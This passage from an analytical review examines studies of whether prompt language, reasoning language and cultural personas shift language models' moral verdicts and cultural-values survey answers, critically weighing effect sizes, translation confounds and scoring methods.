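Some language effects appear even when models refuse nothing and answer in their own words. In Jeripity Venkata's test of personal advice, none of the three models refused any of the 840 requests, and all wrote their advice freely, so neither refusals nor answer format can explain the small shifts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chance is harder to rule out. A standard correction for testing three models would lower the significance threshold to about 0.0167, and the p-values were 0.017 for Claude, just above that threshold, and 0.034 for Gemini, about twice as high.

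*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, though it concerns politics. The researchers had 11 models write roughly 74,000 passages in 16 languages on 14 topics, such as immigration and gender. For each topic and language, a model wrote some passages for a position, some against it and some that were meant to be neutral. The researchers then used software to measure where the neutral passages fell between those for and those against.

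Only 790 replies, about 1%, were refusals. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, the part that depends consistently on the model, the language or the topic. When the researchers dropped every combination of model, language and topic that contained a refusal, language's share rose to 69.5%.

Amayuelas and colleagues also measured a same-language baseline by swapping single words in the prompt for near-synonyms, such as "regarding" for "about". This moved the neutral passages by 0.163 on their scale, while changing the language moved them by 0.284 and changing the model by 0.085. The language effect is larger, but swapping one small word is a mild test because a second translator might have chosen different words throughout the prompt. The researchers had only one translation per language.

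In their results, 88% of the variation in the neutral passages was between passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. Each passage came from a slightly different prompt, and the share hardly fell when the researchers turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words. Anyone who compares two languages using one prompt in each is probably measuring mostly the effect of the prompt's wording.

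## The language the model reasons in

Many models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, and they can reason in a different language from the question. For example, a model can read a dilemma in English and reason about it in Chinese. According to the last of the five explanations, the reasoning language can change the verdict even when the dilemma's wording stays the same.

### People judge differently in a foreign language

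People also make different moral judgments in a foreign language. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) used the footbridge dilemma, in which a train will hit five people unless someone pushes a heavy man into its path. Of 725 students, 18% of those who read the dilemma in their native language would push him, compared with 44% of those who read it in a foreign language. Everyone in a classroom used the same language, so differences between classes could have contributed to the gap. But a smaller experiment that assigned people to a language individually also found a rise, from 20% to 33%.

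The students were either Spanish speakers who had learned English or English speakers who had learned Spanish. These are the shares who would push the man:

| Native language | Asked in Spanish | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 19% | 47% |
| English | 40% | 18% |

If Spanish called up more collectivist values, both groups should have pushed the man more often in Spanish, but each group did so more often in its foreign language. Poor understanding is not a good explanation either. Students who guessed would have moved towards 50% on any question, but in a milder version of the dilemma, where pulling a switch diverts the train towards one man, about 80% chose to sacrifice him in both languages.

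Later research suggests a smaller effect. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 97 results from 19 papers and found an average shift of 0.23 standard deviations towards sacrificing one person. The shift was 0.32 for dilemmas like the footbridge. For everyday moral judgments, which most resemble the Reddit disputes, it was 0.12 and not statistically significant. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes even the effect on footbridge-type dilemmas as very small.

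Researchers also disagree about the cause. Costa and colleagues think a foreign language stirs less emotion, which makes pushing the man feel less repugnant. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found that emotions were weaker in a foreign language, but this didn't explain the change in people's judgments. Geipel and colleagues suggest that a foreign language makes moral norms harder to retrieve.

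Bialek, Milczarski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral* that a foreign language weakens both the urge to avoid harm and the urge to save more lives. In their made-up example, the first urge has a strength of 10 and the second 8. Reducing both by a quarter leaves 7.5 and 6, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.5 and pushing the man becomes a little more acceptable.

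They also asked 103 speakers of Chagga, a Tanzanian language, to rate a man who had sacrificed one villager to save five. Participants rated him about one point more moral, on a ten-point scale, when they heard the story in Swahili, their second language. This might reflect more concern for saving lives or more leniency towards wrongdoing, but the experiment doesn't show which.

### Where the comparison with models breaks down

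The human experiments show that switching language can change a judgment for reasons unrelated to the culture of the people who speak it. But a model learns all its languages from text, rather than one at home and another at school, and it may be fluent in several. Fluency might matter. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) found that more proficient speakers were less likely to choose the sacrifice, but *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi, Gatti and colleagues, 2021) found that proficiency made no difference.

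How foreign a language is to a model also poorly predicts whether the model's judgments will change. Chinese should be more foreign to Claude Sonnet 4 than to Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, but in the experiment by Li and colleagues, Claude's judgments of English Reddit disputes changed less. Claude gave guilty verdicts in 42.7% of cases when it reasoned in English and 40.0% when it reasoned in Chinese, while ERNIE's share fell from 54.9% to 33.7%.

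Researchers also didn't control which language the human participants thought in. A Spanish student could have read the footbridge dilemma in English and thought about it in Spanish. With a model, researchers can at least set the language of its written reasoning, but they can't tell from this which language, if any, its internal computation resembles.

### Separating the story from the reasoning

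Most tests change the language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning together. Li and colleagues varied them separately. In their example, the paternity-test dispute, the model condemned the parents whenever it reasoned in English and sided with them whenever it reasoned in Chinese, regardless of the story's language. Its English reasoning focused on the parents' unfair power over the girlfriend, and its Chinese reasoning focused on protecting the family line.

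The experiment used the 847 Reddit disputes and 1,048 dilemmas from CMoralEval, a Chinese test of moral judgment. The researchers rewrote the Chinese dilemmas as first-person posts like those on Reddit, and translated each set into the other language. Nine models, all released in 2025, judged every story under four conditions, with the story in English or Chinese and the reasoning in English or Chinese.

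Let *Y*(*S*, *R*) be the percentage of guilty verdicts when the story is in language *S* and the reasoning in language *R*, with *E* for English and *C* for Chinese. The two effects are:

input effect = ½ × ( |*Y*(*C*, *E*) − *Y*(*E*, *E*)| + |*Y*(*C*, *C*) − *Y*(*E*, *C*)| )

reasoning effect = ½ × ( |*Y*(*E*, *C*) − *Y*(*E*, *E*)| + |*Y*(*C*, *C*) − *Y*(*C*, *E*)| )

Each formula changes one language, keeps the other fixed and averages the sizes of the two resulting shifts, ignoring their direction. These are DeepSeek-R1's guilty verdicts on the Reddit disputes:

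| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 43.4% | 30.3% |
| Story in Chinese | 37.5% | 31.3% |

Changing the story's language moves DeepSeek's share by 5.9 points in one column and 1.0 in the other, an average input effect of about 3.5 points. Changing the reasoning language moves it by 13.1 and 6.2 points, an average reasoning effect of about 9.7 points.

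DeepSeek's share of guilty verdicts falls by 13 points when it reasons in Chinese, even if it reads the original English story. So neither a bad translation of the story nor a misreading of Chinese can explain the drop. The cause must be the reasoning language or something else that changed along with it.

Li and colleagues report that, on the Reddit disputes, the reasoning effect averaged 7.2 points across the nine models and the input effect averaged 3.5. On the Chinese dilemmas, the averages were 6.9 and 3.3. Models varied widely, with ERNIE's reasoning effect above 20 points on Reddit and both of Claude's effects below 3.

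The ratio is uncertain. Averaging the published results for the individual models gives a reasoning effect of 11.3 points against 7.2 on Reddit, and 6.2 against 2.0 on the Chinese dilemmas. Some of the Reddit figures must be wrong. They imply that changing the reasoning language moves Grok 4's guilty share by about 19 points, but the change reportedly flips only 12% of Grok's verdicts, which is too few to move the share that far. The reasoning effect is larger in both sets of figures, but it may not be twice as large.

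The models don't seem to be more lenient because they adopted Chinese judgments. The human labels that came with the Chinese dilemmas imply that half the narrators were guilty. When the models read these dilemmas in Chinese, they found an average of 32.6% of narrators guilty when reasoning in English and 29.7% when reasoning in Chinese, so reasoning in Chinese moved them slightly further from the labels. This comparison is rough because Li and colleagues had filtered and rewritten the original dilemmas.

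### Similar flip rates, different net shifts

The reasoning language has a larger net effect than the input language, but it does not change more individual verdicts. On the Reddit disputes, changing the input language flipped an average of 18.3% of verdicts, and changing the reasoning language flipped 17.8%. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 16.1% and 13.1%.

When a change of reasoning language flips a model's verdict, the flips mostly go in the same direction. Li and colleagues compared 13,017 pairs of verdicts on Reddit disputes, where only the reasoning language differed within each pair. The verdict flipped in 19.3% of pairs, and 67.9% of those flips went from guilty in English to innocent in Chinese. Switching from English to Chinese therefore made about 13.1% of verdicts more lenient and 6.2% harsher, a net shift of about 7 points towards leniency.

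Flips caused by the input language cancel out more. With a flip rate of 18% and a net shift of 3.5 points, roughly 11% of verdicts would move one way and 7% the other. The direction also differed between models, and input language had no significant overall effect in a regression across all nine models.

This makes sense if translation, like any retelling, makes some narrators seem slightly better and others slightly worse. But the instruction to reason in Chinese is the same for every story, so any effect it has can shift many verdicts in the same direction.

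Many flips probably involve disputes that were already close calls. If the two language changes had affected disputes independently, at least one of them should have flipped about 33% of the Reddit verdicts, but only 22% flipped when both languages changed. Li and colleagues infer that either change alone would flip about half of the unstable verdicts. However, they didn't follow individual disputes, and the second change may have reversed some flips that the first had caused.

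They also ran each condition only once, using the setting that makes a model's word choice least random, so these flip rates have no baseline showing how often judgments change between runs in the same language.

### More lenient, with similar priorities

A model could become more lenient because it sets a higher threshold for judging any act wrong, or because it weighs moral considerations differently. Cultural conditioning would most naturally show up as different weights, for example if loyalty and family authority counted for more in Chinese.

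To distinguish these, Li and colleagues had five AI models rate how much the narrator of each story cared about each moral foundation, from −2 to +2. They split authority into family and institutional authority, because most of the Reddit disputes concern families while the Chinese dilemmas more often concern workplaces or public rules. They then fitted this equation to each model's verdicts in each condition:

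log( *P* / (1 − *P*) ) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × care + *β*₂ × loyalty + …

*P* is the probability of a guilty verdict. The intercept, *β*₀, measures how severe the model is when every foundation scores zero, and each other coefficient measures how much one foundation influences the verdict.

ERNIE's intercept on the English Reddit stories was 0.218 when it reasoned in English and −0.729 when it reasoned in Chinese. For a story that scores zero on every foundation, the chance of a guilty verdict was therefore 55% with English reasoning and 33% with Chinese. Changing the reasoning language moved the nine models' intercepts by an average of 0.36 on the Reddit stories, twice as much as changing the input language did.

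The order of the foundations changed much less. When both the story and the reasoning were switched from English to Chinese, the average rank correlation between the two sets of coefficients was 0.88, where 1 means the same order. Li and colleagues conclude that models apply roughly the same priorities in Chinese, but more leniently.

That is evidence against a strong version of the cultural explanation, but a modest change in priorities could have gone undetected because ranks change only when one coefficient overtakes another. The AI ratings were also unreliable for some foundations. In a check of 40 deliberately difficult cases, they correlated with the average of two human raters' scores at 0.65 for care, but only 0.28 for loyalty and 0.20 for authority.

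The paternity-test dispute, where the model's focus moved from fairness to loyalty, is therefore not typical. Li and colleagues chose their other detailed examples because the foundation ratings shifted a lot. In one, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her because of their child's medical debts, to stop showering together. A model blamed her in English for burdening stressed guests. In Chinese it defended her right to set house rules and added that shared bathing can be awkward "in Chinese family culture", though nothing in the original story places the family in China.

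### Translation and the length of the reasoning

The translations could be partly responsible for the input effect, but the choice of translator seems to matter little for the averages, even if it changes some individual verdicts. DeepSeek-R1 translated the Reddit stories with instructions to adapt them culturally where appropriate, and in one story it changed YouTube clips to videos on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight models with Google Translate, which had no such instructions, the reasoning effect was 7.8 points and the input effect 3.4, close to the original results.

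Shorter reasoning might also make models more lenient. The Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as the English, and lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter explanations. With less reasoning about a dispute, a model might miss grounds for blaming the narrator.

But a count of characters exaggerates the difference. An English word takes five or six characters including the space, while a Chinese word usually takes one or two, so even a faithful Chinese translation of the English reasoning would be much shorter. A better test would compare Chinese and English reasoning with the same number of steps, which Li and colleagues have not done.

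### Is it the reasoning or the instruction?

Models didn't always reason in the language Li and colleagues asked for. They nearly always used Chinese for English stories when asked, but some often failed to use English for Chinese stories. Six models used English at least 94% of the time when asked. DeepSeek did so 74% of the time and Grok 73%. ERNIE did so 37% of the time on the Reddit disputes and never on the Chinese dilemmas. Among the first six models, the effect of the reasoning language was 5.2 points and the effect of the input language was 3.5, so the difference remains but is smaller.

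When ERNIE read the Chinese dilemmas in Chinese, it reasoned in Chinese even when told to reason in English. Yet it gave guilty verdicts 43.6% of the time when told to reason in English and 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. Because it reasoned in Chinese in both conditions, the language of its written reasoning can't explain the 12-point difference. The instruction itself is the most likely cause.

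Kimi K2, a Chinese model that writes no separate reasoning, also became more lenient when everything was in Chinese instead of English. Its share of guilty verdicts on the Reddit disputes fell from 29.9% to 14.8%. A large shift therefore doesn't require written reasoning in Chinese, although such reasoning might still contribute to one in other models.

If the content of a model's reasoning affects its verdicts, they should flip less often between two languages when the reasoning is similar in both. Li and colleagues measured that similarity using embeddings. In the quarter of pairs with the most similar reasoning, 14.5% of verdicts flipped, compared with 19.3% overall. This suggests that the content has some influence, but the flip rate was only about a quarter lower.

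In pairs where both the reasoning and the short explanation of the verdict were very similar, the rate fell to 2.9%. That figure is less informative than it looks because the models gave the explanation after the verdict, so opposite verdicts would naturally come with different explanations.

The instruction that set the language began "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", or the English equivalent. A model could take this as a description of a person as well as a choice of language, and judge as it expects that person to judge. The remark about Chinese family culture is consistent with this.

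To test it, Li and colleagues gave three models 30 stories and compared their verdicts under a standard English prompt with those under two Chinese ones. One Chinese prompt used the native-speaker wording, and the other asked for an answer in Chinese that applied exactly the same ethical principles as in English:

| Model | Flips with the native-speaker prompt | Flips with English principles in Chinese |
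|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3 | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 7.7% |

The researchers take the remaining flips as a sign that the effect is more than a persona. But going by the percentages, the number of flipped stories fell by four for ERNIE and by one each for Qwen3 and Claude. The second Chinese prompt both dropped the native-speaker wording and added a moral instruction, so we can't tell which change made the difference. Some of the remaining flips might also have occurred if both prompts had been in English.

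Li and colleagues also point out that changing the story's language flips verdicts even when the reasoning language stays fixed. So a persona can't explain the effect of the story's language, though it could still explain the effect of the reasoning language.

A clearer test would ask one group of models to write their reasoning in Chinese, without mentioning a native speaker, and ask another to judge as a native Chinese speaker who reasons in English. If only the first group became more lenient, the reasoning language would be the better explanation, whereas if only the second did, the models would be responding to the description of the person. Repeating the test in Spanish or Arabic would show whether the leniency is specific to Chinese.

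## Whether naming a culture does the same as switching language

Li and colleagues set the reasoning language with a prompt that both asked for Chinese and told the model it was a native Chinese speaker. Many studies similarly combine a language with a culture, or use one as a stand-in for the other. A researcher can test the effect of naming a culture on its own by keeping the question in English and adding "You are from China". If the answers change in the same way as when the question is in Chinese, both prompts may draw on the same idea of what Chinese people value. If they change differently, something else about the language is probably involved.

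### The crossed design

In a crossed design, researchers ask every item in every language and name every country in each of those languages. Suppose a model rates how acceptable a set of acts is, from 0 to 100, and gives these average scores (all invented):

| | United States named | India named |
|---|---|---|
| English | 60 | 50 |
| Hindi | 57 | 44 |

Naming India instead of the United States lowers the score by 10 points in English and 13 in Hindi, an average country effect of 11.5 points. Switching from English to Hindi lowers it by 3 points when the prompt names the United States and 6 when it names India, an average language effect of 4.5 points. The two changes interact, because naming India lowers the score by 3 points more in Hindi than in English.

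A study with only the English/United States and Hindi/India prompts would find a gap of 16 points. Researchers who attributed the whole gap to Hindi would overstate the effect of the language more than threefold.

Prompts that name no country can help test whether a Hindi prompt affects the answers mainly by suggesting that the user is Indian. If it does, the gap between English and Hindi should shrink once the prompt names a country, because the model no longer has to guess. If the invented model scored 59 in English and 48 in Hindi with no country named, the gap would be 11 points. The gap is 4.5 points when the prompt names a country, which would suggest that the guess accounted for the other 6.5.

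Testing each language with each named country separates the effect of the language from that of the country, but it doesn't explain why the language matters. The remaining 4.5 points could still come from different values, a harsher translation or misread items.

### Portraying someone and advising someone

Researchers name a culture in two main ways. In cultural persona prompting, they ask the model to answer as someone from that culture, for example "Reply from the perspective of an Indian person". With a user country statement, such as "I am from India", they tell the model where the user is from but don't ask it to adopt a persona.

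Asking a model to portray someone from India and asking it to advise someone from India can produce different answers, even if the model can describe Indian culture accurately. A model portraying an Indian parent might answer that a daughter should accept the husband her family has chosen. If an Indian daughter asks for advice, the same model might explain her parents' view and then tell her that the decision is hers.

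Naming a user's country also gives the model facts about the user's situation. Refusing a marriage or leaving a job can have different consequences in India and in Germany, so an adviser with fixed values could reasonably give different advice in each country. A change in advice after a user says "I am from India" is therefore weak evidence that the model has adopted different values.

Neither method shows the model's default judgment, the one it gives when the prompt mentions no culture. A model might portray a conservative Egyptian convincingly and still give everyone who writes in Arabic the same liberal advice it gives in English.

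### The first comparisons

In 2023, Cao and colleagues gave ChatGPT the questionnaire behind Hofstede's cultural dimensions, in English and in the languages of the countries they named. Later researchers describe the results differently. According to *LLMs and Cultural Values*, ChatGPT's answers generally matched a country better when it was asked in that country's language, while Jeripity Venkata reports that it was highly individualist in every language. Both could be true, since individualism is only one of Hofstede's six dimensions.

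In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) kept everything in English and varied only the country. They asked five GPT models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, ten questions from international values surveys. The models answered first as "an average human being" and then as one born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. The researchers placed the answers on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression, and measured their distance from each country's real position.

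Naming the country in the prompt brought GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o closer to the country's position in the survey for 71 to 81% of countries. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. GPT-4o's answers almost matched those of the Finns surveyed when the prompt named no country, so its portrayal of Finns must be quite inaccurate.

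In 2024, AlKhamissi and colleagues asked four models survey questions in Arabic and English, using personas that specified details such as region, class, age and education. They compared the answers with those of people in Egypt and the United States. According to the summary in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the detailed personas improved the match for underrepresented groups, but the prompt language did not do so consistently. All four models' answers remained closer to those of the Americans.

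### Eleven countries and their languages

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, who wrote *LLMs and Cultural Values*, made the broadest comparison. They asked ten models 63 survey questions and paired each of 11 languages with one country, such as Arabic with Egypt. Leaving aside the prompts that mentioned no perspective, they used three kinds:

- the local language, with an instruction to reply from the perspective of a human
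- the local language, with an instruction to reply from the perspective of, say, a Turkish person
- English, with the same instruction to reply as a Turkish person

They then checked whether the models' answers to each question varied from country to country as people's answers do, with a correlation of 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. Changing only the language gave an average correlation of 0.10 on Hofstede's dimensions and 0.23 on questions from the World Values Survey. Naming the culture in English gave 0.53 and 0.44. Doing both gave 0.28 and 0.38, so the models matched people less well when the culture was named in the local language than when it was named in English.

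The question about the importance of religion, one of those the models handled best, illustrates these correlations. On a scale from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important), people in Egypt averaged 1.03. The models averaged 1.89 when asked in Arabic, 1.23 when asked in Arabic to take an Arab perspective, and 1.08 when asked in English to take one. People in India averaged 1.56, and the models averaged 2.70, 1.76 and 1.27 for the corresponding Hindi and English prompts. The English persona came closest in Egypt, but in India it overstated how religious people say they are, so the Hindi persona came slightly closer. In Germany, the English persona understated the importance of religion, averaging 3.28 when people there averaged 2.73.

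A second comparison took one country at a time and asked whether the models' pattern of answers over 23 questions resembled the pattern for its people. These are some of the correlations:

| Country | Local language only | Local language, culture named | English, culture named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Russia | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| China | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Turkey | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
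| India | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| United States | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Average of all 11 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

On this measure, naming the culture works about equally well in either language on average, though not in every country. The persona did better in the local language for China, Turkey and India, and worse for Egypt and Russia. For the United States, the last two columns come from the same English prompt, so the 0.01 difference between them is chance.

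The averages are high partly because the models resemble Americans, Germans, the Dutch and the Japanese whatever the prompt. A fairer test is how much better a model matches a country when the prompt targets that country than when it targets others. Using the local language alone improved the correlation by 0.08, while naming the culture improved it by 0.16, whether the prompt was in English or the local language. The models resembled Russians less when asked in Russian than when asked in other languages.

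Changing the language, however, made the answers vary between countries about as much as the personas did, and more on Hofstede's questions. Most of that variation had little to do with how the countries really differ.

Translation may be part of the reason. When the models played 11 nationalities in English, every persona answered identically worded questions. In the local languages, each persona answered a different translation, so imprecise translation could add differences unrelated to culture. But people had answered the same official translations of the World Values Survey questions, so a harsh Arabic phrase should make the model's Arabic answers more like Egyptians' answers.

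English was the only language that Bulté and Rigouts Terryn combined with other countries' personas, so their design isn't fully crossed. They never asked a model in Arabic to answer as a Japanese person, for example. Their results show that a model with a Turkish persona answers differently in Turkish and in English, but not whether prompting in Turkish would also make an American persona's answers more Turkish.

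### Chinese and American personas

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave ten Chinese and ten American models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 19 World Values Survey items on whether acts such as divorce are justifiable. Each model answered 20 times in every combination of language (English or Chinese) and persona (Chinese, American or none).

The researchers scored how closely each model's answers resembled those of individual Chinese and American people, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for the same pattern of answers. On the survey items, a language that matched the person's nationality raised the similarity by 0.042, and a matching persona raised it by 0.038. On the questionnaire, the gains were 0.017 and 0.014. The two effects were nearly equal and almost independent, so using both raised the similarity by about the sum of the separate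 gains.

That contradicts the large advantage for personas in the 11-country comparison, but both effects were tiny. With no persona, the models were more similar to Americans than to Chinese people by 0.30 on the survey items, about seven times the gain from switching language. The questionnaire also distinguishes poorly between the two nations. The average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, so a model that gave exactly those average answers would still not score as closer to Chinese people.

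The wording of the persona may also affect the answers. Haslett and colleagues wrote only "You are from China" or "You are a Chinese national", while Bulté and Rigouts Terryn explicitly told the models to reply from a culture's perspective. The shorter wording could leave a model's answers mostly unchanged because it states a nationality without an instruction to answer from that perspective.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, used the same combinations of language and persona with four GPT models and two DeepSeek models. They scored the answers on Hofstede's six dimensions and added up the distances from China's published scores. Dividing their totals by the number of models and dimensions gives these average distances, on scales of roughly 0 to 100:

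| | No country named | China named |
|---|---|---|
| English | 37 | 26 |
| Chinese | 32 | 29 |

Switching to Chinese reduced the total distance by 15.2%, and naming China in English reduced it by 29.8%. Doing both reduced it more than Chinese alone but less than naming China in English. The order was the same in the 11-country comparison on Hofstede's dimensions. But the models varied a lot. GPT-4.1 came closest to China when the prompt was in Chinese and named no country, while both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States under every prompt.

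Luther and Brown also changed the questions from "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel". This wording names no country, so a question in Chinese may lead the model to describe the average Chinese person. Some of the language effect may therefore be a change in whom the model is describing.

The way Hofstede's scores work is a more serious problem. Each dimension is a weighted sum of average answers plus a constant that the researcher chooses. For individualism, where *m* with a number is the average answer to that question, the formula is:

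individualism = 35 × (*m*₄ − *m*₁) + 35 × (*m*₉ − *m*₆) + *C*

Nobody has published the constants behind the countries' scores, so the distance between a model and a country depends partly on an arbitrary choice of *C*. Suppose China's score is 20 and a model moves from 40 in English to 30 in Chinese. The model seems to have moved 10 points closer to China. If *C* were 30 points lower, the same answers would score 10 in English and 0 in Chinese, and the model would have moved 10 points further away. A different choice of *C* could therefore change the percentages that Luther and Brown report a good deal.

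### Advice to users who say where they are from

In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, the models gave advice as themselves, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India" in the prompt. In one of the ten dilemmas, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while ageing parents need support. In another, a newly married woman's husband wants her to give up her career. Each dilemma ends with "What should I do?"

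There were four conditions: English or the local language, with or without the country. These are average scores for all three models together, from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), with 30 replies behind each country's figure:

| Country | Local language, no country stated | Local language, country stated | English, country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
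| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Average of eight countries | 3.91 | 3.73 | 3.70 |

Across the eight countries where the local language was not English, stating the country lowered the average score by about 0.17 when the prompt was already in the local language. When the country was already stated, switching from English to the local language changed the average by only about 0.03.

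With no country stated, English prompts scored about 4.2, so the local languages lowered the score by roughly 0.3. That gap almost vanished when the prompt stated the country, as expected if language mainly serves as a clue to where the user lives. The Hindi results fit this explanation well, since Hindi points strongly to India and the models' advice in Hindi was already almost as collectivist as their English advice to someone who said they were from India. Spanish is a weaker clue to the user's country, and stating Mexico made a bigger difference. The Chinese results fit less well, because Chinese also points mainly to one country, yet stating China still lowered the score by 0.45.

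The English baseline is uncertain because the AI judges that scored the advice were told which country each user was supposed to come from. A judge might score the same advice as more collectivist if told the user is Indian. One accidental check suggests this made little difference. When no country was stated, the prompts for Nigeria and the United States were identical, and the replies scored 4.17 and 4.23.

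The average of 0.03 also doesn't show the two small, statistically uncertain shifts mentioned earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved about 0.14 points towards collectivism, and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved about as far towards individualism. GPT-5.4 moved 0.094 points towards individualism, which was not statistically significant.

The result doesn't establish Jeripity Venkata's conclusion that GPT-5.4 responds to the stated country and not to the language. GPT-5.4's shift was about two-thirds the size of Gemini's and in the same direction, so the two models may hardly differ. The contrast between Claude and Gemini is better supported. They differ by 0.28 points, which is about three times the likely error, according to a rough calculation from their p-values.

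These results depend on ten dilemmas, which were translated into the other languages with Google Translate. The judges' scores correlated at only 0.575. A language's usual level of formality could also matter, since a polite Hindi reply may sound more respectful of parents than a casual English one with the same advice. Stating the country in both languages doesn't remove that difference in formality.

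### Saudi and American personas

Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, avoided the problem with Hofstede's constants by subtracting an American persona's scores from a matching Saudi persona's, which cancels the constant. They then compared the result with the published difference between the two countries. They used JEV, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. It returns only a probability for each answer option, not text.

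JEV answered Hofstede's 24 questions in English and Arabic, as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas matched by age and gender, and also with no persona. In the main version of the experiment, the difference between the Saudi and American personas was 87% of the published difference when JEV answered in English and 62% when it answered in Arabic.

These percentages measure only how far the answers moved in the right direction. Write *d* for the model's difference on all six dimensions and *h* for the published one. The two measures are:

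share = (*d* · *h*) / |*h*|²

discrepancy = |*d* − *h*| / |*h*|

The dot means multiplying the two differences on each dimension and adding the results, and the bars mean the overall length of a difference. If two countries differ by 10 points on one dimension and 0 on another, and a model's personas differ by 9 points on the first and 6 on the second, the share is 90% but the discrepancy is √(1² + 6²) / 10, or 61%.

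JEV's results were similar. The discrepancy was 62% in English and 60% in Arabic, where a model that showed no difference between the nationalities would get 100%. JEV made Saudis 43 points less indulgent than Americans, while the published difference is 16. It also made them 33 points less oriented towards the long term, while the published scores put them 10 points higher. So personas in Arabic were less distinct from one another than those in English, but their overall error was about the same.

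Asseri and Asseri then varied the language of the persona description separately from the language of the questions, using a somewhat different prompt. This was the share of the published difference in each case:

| | Description in English | Description in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in English | 103.5% | 97.2% |
| Questions in Arabic | 71.6% | 70.2% |

Arabic questions lowered the share by an average of 29.5 points, but an Arabic description lowered it by only 3.9. The loss was especially clear on certain questions. For example, the Saudi personas agreed more strongly than the American ones in English that nobody should break an organisation's rules, but the two groups answered almost alike in Arabic. The Arabic wording of that statement may be responsible, or JEV, which was trained mainly on English, may handle such statements less well in Arabic. The experiment used only one translation,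 so it can't separate these two explanations.

JEV's answers without a persona are the most informative for the comparison with language. On a scale where 0 is the position of its American personas and 1 is that of its Saudi personas, JEV without a persona was at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. It could produce recognisably Saudi answers when given a Saudi persona, but asking in Arabic didn't move its answers in that direction.

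The one exception among the eight ways of presenting the questions was asking JEV to predict what an undescribed survey respondent would choose. JEV was then at 0.13 in English and 0.53 in Arabic. It seems to have treated Arabic as a clue about the respondent, so Arabic could bring out something like the Saudi persona, but only in this task.

### What a strong persona effect proves

If a model's answers change a lot when a prompt tells it to answer as an Indian, it must have learned something about how Indians differ from other people. A weak language effect then can't be due to the model having too little information about the culture to reflect it. But this doesn't show that asking a question in Hindi makes the model use that information. JEV, for example, has a strong persona effect but almost no corresponding language effect in its default answers.

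The model's idea of a culture may also be a stereotype. When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked about an ideal job, Gemini's answer as a Dutch person was to lead bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama began several of its answers as a Russian with "Comrade". Survey scores can hide this, because stereotypes often exaggerate real differences between countries. A model that portrays every Egyptian as devout and every Dutch person as secular will get a high correlation on the importance of religion.

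A weak persona effect is less conclusive than a strong one, because a simple prompt such as "You are from Vietnam" may not bring out all that a model knows about a culture. Dang and colleagues found that more detailed cultural prompts brought models closer to survey answers than basic ones did, especially for Vietnam and India, although the improvement for Llama was not significant. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), prompts found by search software beat hand-written ones in most of the settings tested. But the software was looking for prompts that reduced the distance from the survey, so it may also have found wording that moved the scores closer without drawing on knowledge of the culture.

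Defenders of cultural conditioning can reasonably reply that a model given an Indian persona in English probably draws heavily on what English speakers write about Indians, while a model asked a question in Hindi might draw on what Hindi speakers write about themselves. Both shifts in the model's answers would then be cultural but different, and the Hindi one could be more authentic. On this view, a language effect very different from the persona effect is not evidence against cultural conditioning.

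The results so far give that reply little support. If the local language supplied an insider's view, prompting a persona in that language should usually bring its answers closer to those of local people. In the 11-country comparison, it did so for China, Turkey and India but made the match worse for Egypt and Russia. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) paired each of four societies with each of four languages. It found that prompts in other languages sometimes made the models' answers differ more between societies, but did not consistently make those differences more accurate.

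Comparing the shifts question by question would be a more direct test. If Hindi and an Indian persona draw on the same idea of India, the answers that change most when the model plays an Indian should also change most when it is asked in Hindi, and in the same direction. An overall shift of 5 points from each would be little evidence of a shared source if the persona changed the answers about marriage and Hindi changed the answers about tax.

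## Whether the shifts match what speakers of the language judge

If prompting a model in a language makes its answers reflect the values of that language's speakers, switching from English to Turkish should move the answers towards what Turkish speakers think. The other four explanations give no general reason to expect this, so checking for such a shift is the test that could most strengthen or weaken the case for cultural conditioning.

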